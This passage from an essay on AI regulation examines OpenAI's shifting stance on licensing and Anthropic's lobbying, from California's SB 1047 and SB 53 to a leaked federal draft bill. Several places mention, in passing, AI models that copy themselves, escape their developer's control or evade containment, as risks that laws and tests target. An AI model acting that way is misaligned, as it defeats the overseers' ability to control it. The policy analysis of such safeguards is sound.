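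The commission tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 its regulatory staff stopped reporting to the general manager who ran its development programmes, but the same commissioners stayed in charge of both regulation and development. Public distrust grew in the early 1970s, as companies ordered dozens of large reactors and the commission's own scientists questioned whether the emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and a separate agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over research and promotion.

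After the division, regulators could reject a reactor without neglecting a duty to promote atomic energy. The new commission still depended on the industry for much of its information and many of its trained staff, and companies had as strong a reason to lobby it as before. Congress had given the commission its powers and could take them back, as it had just shown by abolishing the commission's predecessor.

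## OpenAI's call for licensing and its later reversal

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman asked a U.S. Senate subcommittee to create an agency that could stop companies, including his own, from building powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous". Some people saw the 2023 proposal as an attempt to shut out competitors, and others saw it as an honest warning. Either motive should have led OpenAI to keep calling for licensing.

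### What the licence would have covered

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Altman proposed three rules when Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as showing that they could not copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) used the softer phrase "licensing or registration requirements". Registration can mean only that a company tells the government about a model, so the written version left room for a much weaker law.

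Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use and modify) would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for later systems, closer to artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do at the time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would therefore probably not have needed one.

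These exemptions answer the simplest charge of regulatory capture, because most start-ups would have been exempt. Licensing would instead have hindered well-funded companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Suppose a challenger borrows $2 billion at 10% interest to train a model and then waits six months for a licence. The delay costs it $100 million in interest while it has nothing to sell, but a market leader in the same queue can keep selling its existing model. A licence that an agency can revoke also suits a company that runs its models on computers it controls, as OpenAI did, because it can switch them off, whereas a developer that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies.

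Auditors would have gained customers, and AI specialists would have gained posts at the agency. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend other people. A company that helps choose its own regulator has an obvious conflict of interest, even if a senator invited the suggestion. When asked about his pay, Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he still had an interest in his company's success and in his influence over policy.

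### How critics used the conflict of interest

Several people at the hearing warned of regulatory capture without accusing Altman of seeking it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, said badly designed rules might only "keep out the little players". He still wanted an agency and a safety review before any model reached 100 million people. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked scientific staff. Altman himself warned against burdens that OpenAI could bear but a smaller company could not.

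Later critics were more likely to attack motives. In the autumn of 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of two other laboratories of lobbying for regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to burden open-source competitors. Both men had interests of their own, since Meta published its models for download and Ng ran a fund that built AI start-ups.

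Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, attacked both the motives behind the call for licensing and licensing itself. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that licensing would help companies hide their products behind secrecy and entrench their monopoly power. He compared OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered contaminated peanuts to be retested until they passed, despite a certification system, and nine people died. This comparison is a stronger argument against licensing than Altman's motives are, because any company that controls its own tests could do the same. Altman's proposal for outside audits would meet part of the objection if the auditors could choose what to test.

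Dobbe also complained that OpenAI asked for regulation in public "while silently lobbying against it". He had some evidence for this.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which imposes strict duties on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission. At a meeting in June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. That September, the company argued in a paper sent to officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself high risk, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and asked for exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as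 drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead, it gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that one new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The documents do not show how much OpenAI influenced this outcome, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

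The paper also contradicts Altman's testimony less directly than it seems. OpenAI wrote it eight months before the Senate hearing, and it concerned products already in use, while the proposed licence concerned more powerful models that did not yet exist. A person could sincerely want light rules for existing products and strict rules for future models. That combination also suited OpenAI, because it put off the expensive rules. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, and then withdrew the threat.

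### The turn against approval

The first serious American test of OpenAI's call for regulation came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, but not to obtain a licence. OpenAI opposed it in August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that Congress should set such rules and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the letter had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

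OpenAI's preference for federal law was a respectable reason to oppose a state bill, but the company did not hold to it. By September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was urging states to legislate until Congress acted.

In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, OpenAI sent the White House a submission (Lehane, 2025) that opened with a line from Trump's executive order about American "global dominance". Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a wider shift among leading AI companies, from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman answered "disastrous". The question was loaded, and Altman said at the same hearing that he still favoured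 sensible regulation, but he did not defend the kind of approval he had proposed in 2023.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna became major donors to Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. OpenAI (2026) later listed that law among the state measures it supports. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not itself giving money to such groups, so Brockman's donations do not prove what its policy was. But a legislator could reasonably give less weight to OpenAI's support for the law because the company's president funded a group that campaigned against the sponsor.

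### Mandatory tests without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national system that kept much of the 2023 plan but left out the licence. The proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for annual independent audits and, once the government has enough staff and expertise, a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would carry out the evaluation and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks.

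According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman was in Washington that week asking lawmakers to reject proposals for federal approval and to pay for more testing. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed the plan partly because testing by a civilian agency would not turn into a licensing regime.

The deadline matters as much as the missing veto. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and pointed out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with them. Congress could weaken the system by underfunding the agency. OpenAI did ask for generous funding, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted the agency to miss its deadlines. The review also questioned the plan's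 reliance on a new industry of private assessors. It suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

OpenAI changed its position again in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". He also endorsed four California bills, including one on the independence of AI auditors and another that would require audits of chatbots used by children. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) overstates the change, since the June plan had already called for binding national rules.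 The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's support could influence the governor's decision but not their text. Lehane still did not ask for the government to have the power to refuse a release.

### Which explanation fits

If OpenAI had wanted licensing as a barrier against competitors, one would expect it to have pushed harder for it as they caught up. By early 2025, several companies had models comparable to OpenAI's, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a strong one for anyone to download. Yet OpenAI turned against licensing. Someone who sees its original call as an attempt at regulatory capture can reply that licensing had lost its commercial value, since an American agency could delay OpenAI but not DeepSeek. That is plausible, but it changes the theory to one in which OpenAI favours whatever rule suits it at the time, and almost any conduct would fit that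 theory.

The view that Altman was sincere has a similar problem. Marcus, who had no reason to flatter Altman, told the senators that Altman's fear was apparent to anyone sitting beside him. Altman had also warned at the hearing that regulation might let China move ahead, so he could have been honest about both fears and come to worry more about China than about unlicensed models. But in 2023 he had tied the licence to the approach of artificial general intelligence and to capabilities such as helping to make biological agents. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development, and abilities that raised concerns about biological misuse. Altman was therefore asking Congress not to require approval when the conditions he had given for a licence were closer than ever to being met.

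The change of president explains OpenAI's tone in 2025 better than it explains the company's whole shift on regulation, because OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 five months before Trump took office.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI risked little by asking for licensing in 2023. Congress had no licensing bill ready to pass, and the offer won goodwill from senators who were used to companies resisting regulation. Once a bill had definitions, penalties and a date, OpenAI had more to lose by supporting it. Blumenthal described this pattern at the hearing when he complained of industries that favour rules, "but not those rules", though he thought Altman's willingness was genuine. This explanation fits the lobbying in Brussels, the opposition to SB 1047 and the plan for tests without a veto. OpenAI need not have acted in bad faith, because people often favour a rule in outline and dislike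 every draft of it. The explanation fits less well with OpenAI's endorsement in September 2026 of binding bills it had not supported before, which a real change of belief may partly explain.

Public evidence is not enough to distinguish these motives any further, though internal messages from 2023 might be. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their character instead of the regulation of their companies. Altman's change of mind is a poor guide to whether licensing is a good idea.

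### Who else took up the idea

Some supporters of the proposal had no stake in OpenAI. Senator Lindsey Graham compared an AI licence to the licence a nuclear power station needs. Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, so the idea of an agency did not originate with Altman. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license advanced AI. Their version was stricter than Altman's in some respects. It covered models as capable as GPT-4, which was already on sale, as well as high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The outline, which Congress did not enact, also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

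The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, keeps licensing only for auditors, the organisations that check developers' work. A Commerce Department official would license them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). IAPP noted that the draft behind the bill gave no federal agency a veto over new models, but the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk summarises such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This emergency power is the provision closest to the power Altman proposed in 2023, but the government would not have to approve each model first. CBS News reported that OpenAI has endorsed only parts of the bill.

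## Anthropic's campaign for AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked for AI regulation more consistently than OpenAI and has drafted some of it. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it has always presented itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously. Some critics say it wants strict laws to hold back its competitors, while others say it weakens laws to protect itself. Its record from 2024 to 2026 contains evidence for both claims.

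### The amendments to SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer also had to guard against "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. According to *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, the protocol had to describe the developer's tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. California's attorney general could sue to enforce any part of the bill.

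In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to change the bill. Its letter recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would punish companies that caused a catastrophe instead of prescribing how to avoid one. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. The legislature made many of the changes. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

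The amendments would have benefited every large developer by reducing the state's power to punish poor precautions before anyone was hurt. Anthropic's argument for them was reasonable, since nobody knew in 2024 which precautions worked, and a law could have required useless ones. But deterrence works badly for very large harms. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay for only a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

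Amodei explained his strategy in a long post in December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed in full. He had concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and the large companies hated the bill. He spent hours a day on it for several weeks, sketching alternative structures, discussing them with the bill's sponsor and writing most of the letter. He also read economists' work on regulatory capture and decided that capture was real in some industries, but that critics' application of the idea to AI made almost no sense.

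Even the weakened bill was vetoed, which supports his reading of the politics. A company that only wanted to protect itself might have asked for the same amendments, but it would have had little reason to support the bill afterwards. Amodei says one investor made Mafia-like threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a law mainly about transparency. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million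 per violation.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that start-ups should not bear unnecessary burdens. A company that already publishes its safety plans spends little to comply, while any competitor that has stopped publishing must start again. Amodei says that Anthropic had wanted a stronger law, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep one other large developer neutral.

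In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them.

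Sacks had an interest too, as a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in many AI companies. His charge is weak against SB 53 because of that exemption, but stronger against the growing number of state laws, since a small company may need a lawyer to find out which ones apply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) describes a later version of his argument, that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers. Thresholds based on computing power, unlike those based on revenue, tend to reach smaller companies over time because computing gets cheaper.

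### Rival political funds

Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one. Leading the Future, the group backed by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025, about three times what Anthropic gave.

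Both groups' donors had commercial reasons to give. Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio companies would save money under light rules. Public First Action supports export limits on advanced chips, which make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic. It also opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger protections. That position is harder to explain by self-interest, since large developers usually prefer one national set of rules to separate rules in each state.

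Legislators can check testimony about computing thresholds, but campaign money gives a member of Congress who owes a seat to Public First Action, or fears Leading the Future, a reason to agree with the donor whatever the argument. Anthropic's best justification for giving money is the size of the opposing fund, because without the $40 million, candidates would have heard mostly from one side, though the same reasoning would justify Leading the Future in raising more.

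### From the framework to the leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework went beyond transparency and asked for compulsory testing by outside evaluators and government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state laws to remain in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

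On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed that the bill was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

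Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It is before committees in the U.S. House of Representatives and has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill and Anthropic's draft have a similar structure, so the differences between them show what the draft would have changed.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
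| Who pays the evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, but fewer causes |
| State laws displaced | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
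| Who can update the standards | The Commerce Department | Congress |

### Who checks the developers

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of inspection. An annual audit would check only whether developers follow their own safety plans, and the auditor would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the plans are good enough and report at least every six months. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unsafe.

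Anthropic's draft also required outside evaluation but set no standards for the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Developers would gain most from the lack of standards. New evaluation companies would also gain, because they could enter the market without convincing an official that they were competent, and established evaluators would lose customers to them.

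Licences would benefit the verifiers that hold them by limiting the number of competitors, and the FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verification, praised the bill for allowing verifiers to improve their methods and the government to revoke licences. Fathom may well be right, but the bill would also make its own idea law.

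In both texts, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's draft did not allow the payment to depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual audits. Neither rule removes the evaluator's hope of being hired again. The FRONTIER Act goes further by forbidding the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and by requiring a yearly report to Congress on whether the licensed verifiers are independent.

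### Who can stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That first order could last up to 45 days, and no court could lift it in that time unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and hold a hearing if the developer asked for one. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and a court could cancel the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

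Under Anthropic's draft, to block a model, Commerce would first have had to make its own case to a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

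Any developer whose model the government wanted to stop would gain from this clause. If a company earns $100 million a day from its main model, a 45-day suspension would cost it $4.5 billion, and some of its customers might never return. Anthropic had more reason than most to fear a suspension. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government had already used such a power informally, and badly, against Anthropic's model Fable 5.

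The public also benefits when courts can protect a company from a vindictive government, but the FRONTIER Act contains other protections against such a government. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft had a similar limit, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bills differ mainly in the first few weeks of a dispute, when the FRONTIER Act would keep a suspect model off the market while the parties argued, and Anthropic's draft would keep it on the market until a judge was persuaded to remove it.

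### Which harms count, and which state laws survive

Both texts use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so neither would count a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody. Anthropic's draft covered risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Developers gain from both the shorter list and the high figures, but Anthropic did not invent the figures for its own benefit, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also chose them.

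The two texts also overlap on state law. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as those the FRONTIER Act would preempt. Neither text would preempt child-safety laws. But Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

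The savings from a single national law would have come partly from overriding laws Anthropic had supported. Amodei says the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. Anthropic's draft would have displaced much of it without giving any federal agency the power to write stronger standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, said a law that overrides state protections should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology.

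The FRONTIER Act is more flexible. The Commerce Department would review the Act's requirements for safety plans every year. It could also raise the revenue, spending and computing thresholds, but not lower them. The law could therefore cover fewer companies over time, which would help growing challengers.

Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other places. Hashim, who thought the draft was a bad bill overall, praised its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research. These provisions would benefit the public, as well as developers that already spend heavily on security, since less careful competitors would have to catch up.

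### Strict rules for rivals or weak rules for itself

The provisions on security and containment best support the accusation that Anthropic wants to exclude rivals, because smaller developers are least able to afford a secure data centre. Some critics think the real target is open models, which people can run without paying Anthropic. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, collected such reactions to Amodei's December post. One user asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to give Anthropic more power over who could develop AI.

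Most of the draft fits poorly with the accusation that Anthropic is trying to cripple its competitors. Self-certified evaluators would be cheap, which would help smaller companies most. Court protection would also make Anthropic's competitors difficult to shut down, which a company with that aim would be unlikely to want.

The opposite accusation fits more of the draft. The evaluators without standards, the judge who owes no deference to officials, the shorter list of harms and the limits on states would all have made regulation less burdensome for Anthropic. Hashim concluded that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also thought the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it.

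The accusations are compatible if they apply to different clauses. A self-interested developer would want strict rules on whatever it already does well and weak rules on whatever could stop it from selling its models. The draft and the support for SB 53 both come close to this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove self-interest, because a developer that sincerely believed in its own safety methods and distrusted the government of the day would write much the same bill.

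Some of Anthropic's conduct fits neither accusation. Amodei says that after SB 53 passed, the company promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If his description of the bills is accurate, they would have imposed new costs on Anthropic in each state.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics within days of the leak. He said congressional offices had asked what the Advanced AI Framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a few of them. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing the pace of frontier development, were too new to put into legal language.

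Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. He argued that common rules made sense for disclosure and incident reports, and said the draft preserved state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. Some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law that left the states unrestricted, so a bill without preemption might never pass. But he admitted the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

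He defended the role of the courts by comparing it to workplace safety law, which lets officials ask a judge to act quickly against an imminent danger. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

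Amodei went further in a December post answering Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and that people now had to judge them by their actions. Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had presented the text as if it were a complete bill, and the text's preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the text himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it, as he had done for SB 1047.

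He insisted that the company's position had not changed. It would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on releases when safety problems arose. It also held that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. He said he would personally take part in lobbying over the following months.

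Amodei's admission that he hadn't read the text makes a deliberate plot by him less likely, but it is an uncomfortable defence, because he said in the same post that he had told his team to draft it to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. The spokesperson also said in October that Congress should act on these policies, which fits poorly with Amodei's later description of the text as less than a first draft. Congressional staff who received it in September or October could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive would later call part of it a mistake.

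Amodei also gave a substantive reason for putting courts first. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models often follows no disciplined procedure and may approve them too easily, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He conceded that Anthropic was not free of bias, but asked critics not to automatically dismiss its practical experience of training and releasing models.

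He is right that a rule that sounds strict can be lenient in practice. But the FRONTIER Act limits the Commerce Secretary's power by requiring written reasons, a hearing on request and eventual court review, so it already has much of the restraint on officials that he wants. His argument supports making officials explain themselves much more than it supports leaving the model on the market while they do so.

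The leak did more to improve the text than declaring a conflict of interest would have. Members of Congress knew who had written the text, but they may not have noticed that it required the judge to weigh one kind of harm and allowed the judge to ignore another. Outside lawyers noticed this within days, and Anthropic promised to revise the preemption clause only after they had read the text.

### The stock listing and the MisAnthropic Statement

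On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning charity, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause development on its own if it could not show that its models were safe, and the organisers criticised it for this too. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

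Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market the next day. A listing does not create a financial interest in regulation, since the founders, staff and early investors already owned shares, but it makes the interest larger and easier to see. Suppose that a listed developer is worth $500 billion, and that a new law raises the chance of a long suspension of its best model from 1% to 3%. If a suspension would reduce the company's value by a fifth, the law costs its shareholders about $2 billion as soon as investors believe it will pass. Executives who own shares, or who need to raise more money by selling them, will feel some of that loss. (Anthropic has an unusual trust with a role in choosing its directors, which is meant to counter such pressure.)

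A listing also lets investors sue a company that misleads them about its risks, so the warnings in a prospectus carry more weight than those in an essay. They carry only slightly more, because lawyers put alarming warnings into nearly every prospectus to protect the company later.

Amodei had already responded to some of the statement's arguments in October, in a long reply to a list of complaints from Calvin. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the revised safety policy as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry only if it stayed at the frontier. He also accepted that some of Calvin's examples, including the leaked bill, were mistakes.

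The organisers of the statement also had interests. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, and gave up his shares in 2024 after critics said that SB 1047, which the center's campaigning arm sponsored, would bring the company customers. Publishing the statement a day before the listing could have hurt Anthropic's share price, which would suit a competitor, but the timing would equally suit sincere critics who wanted as many people as possible to read the statement.

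These interests can't explain all the signatures. Some signatories want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster, so they would gain from opposite policies. The statement also doesn't depend much on trust in Hendrycks, because anyone can compare Anthropic's safety policy before February 2026 with the version that replaced it.

### What a costly signal would look like

Outsiders cannot observe Amodei's motives directly, but they can look for a costly signal, an act that costs more than an insincere person would gain from it. If a reputation for safety brings a developer $100 million in extra profit, a company that cares only about money would pay up to that much for it. A $40 million donation therefore would not distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. A $300 million sacrifice would, because only a company that valued safety for its own sake would make it.

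A developer's support for an AI law is usually weak evidence that it is sincere about safety, because the law imposes costs on its competitors too. The evidence is stronger if the law would hurt the developer more than its rivals, or if supporting it makes powerful enemies. It is weakest if the developer already does what the law requires, as Anthropic said it did with SB 53.

In his October reply, Amodei listed acts from the previous year in which he thought Anthropic had given up a good deal. They included helping to pass SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular, strictly filtering for biological misuse, delaying the release of its powerful Mythos model and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He also listed the conflict with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot and did not think any of the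 acts was a scheme, but he thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

Some of these measures would also have partly paid for themselves. Refusing Chinese customers costs sales but makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy the models. Filters annoy legitimate biologists but reduce the risk of a disaster that could destroy the company. The political donations amount to less than 1% of a year's sales, even at the $7 billion annual rate that Amodei cited in October 2025.

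The dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest candidate for a costly signal. Anthropic could have kept a powerful customer by giving way, but it accepted a blacklisting that could also drive away other companies doing business with the military. However, the dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a government that could stop it from releasing them. The change to its safety policy in February suggests less willingness to make sacrifices, since Anthropic withdrew a promise when keeping it might soon have become expensive.

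Amodei attributes part of the Trump administration's hostility toward Anthropic to the company's campaign for state AI laws, which it continued after Sacks had made that hostility plain. Conservatives have not rewarded the company for its federal proposals either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. A company interested only in quick profit would probably have stayed quiet, though one that expected regulation to become popular might have accepted a bad year or two in return for later influence.

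The leaked draft does not qualify, because its most important clauses reduced the risks to Anthropic. An endorsement of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be much better evidence. Those orders would let an official take Anthropic's best-selling model off the market for 45 days before any court could review the decision, and the government holding that power had already blacklisted the company.

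## Competitors who ask to slow down together

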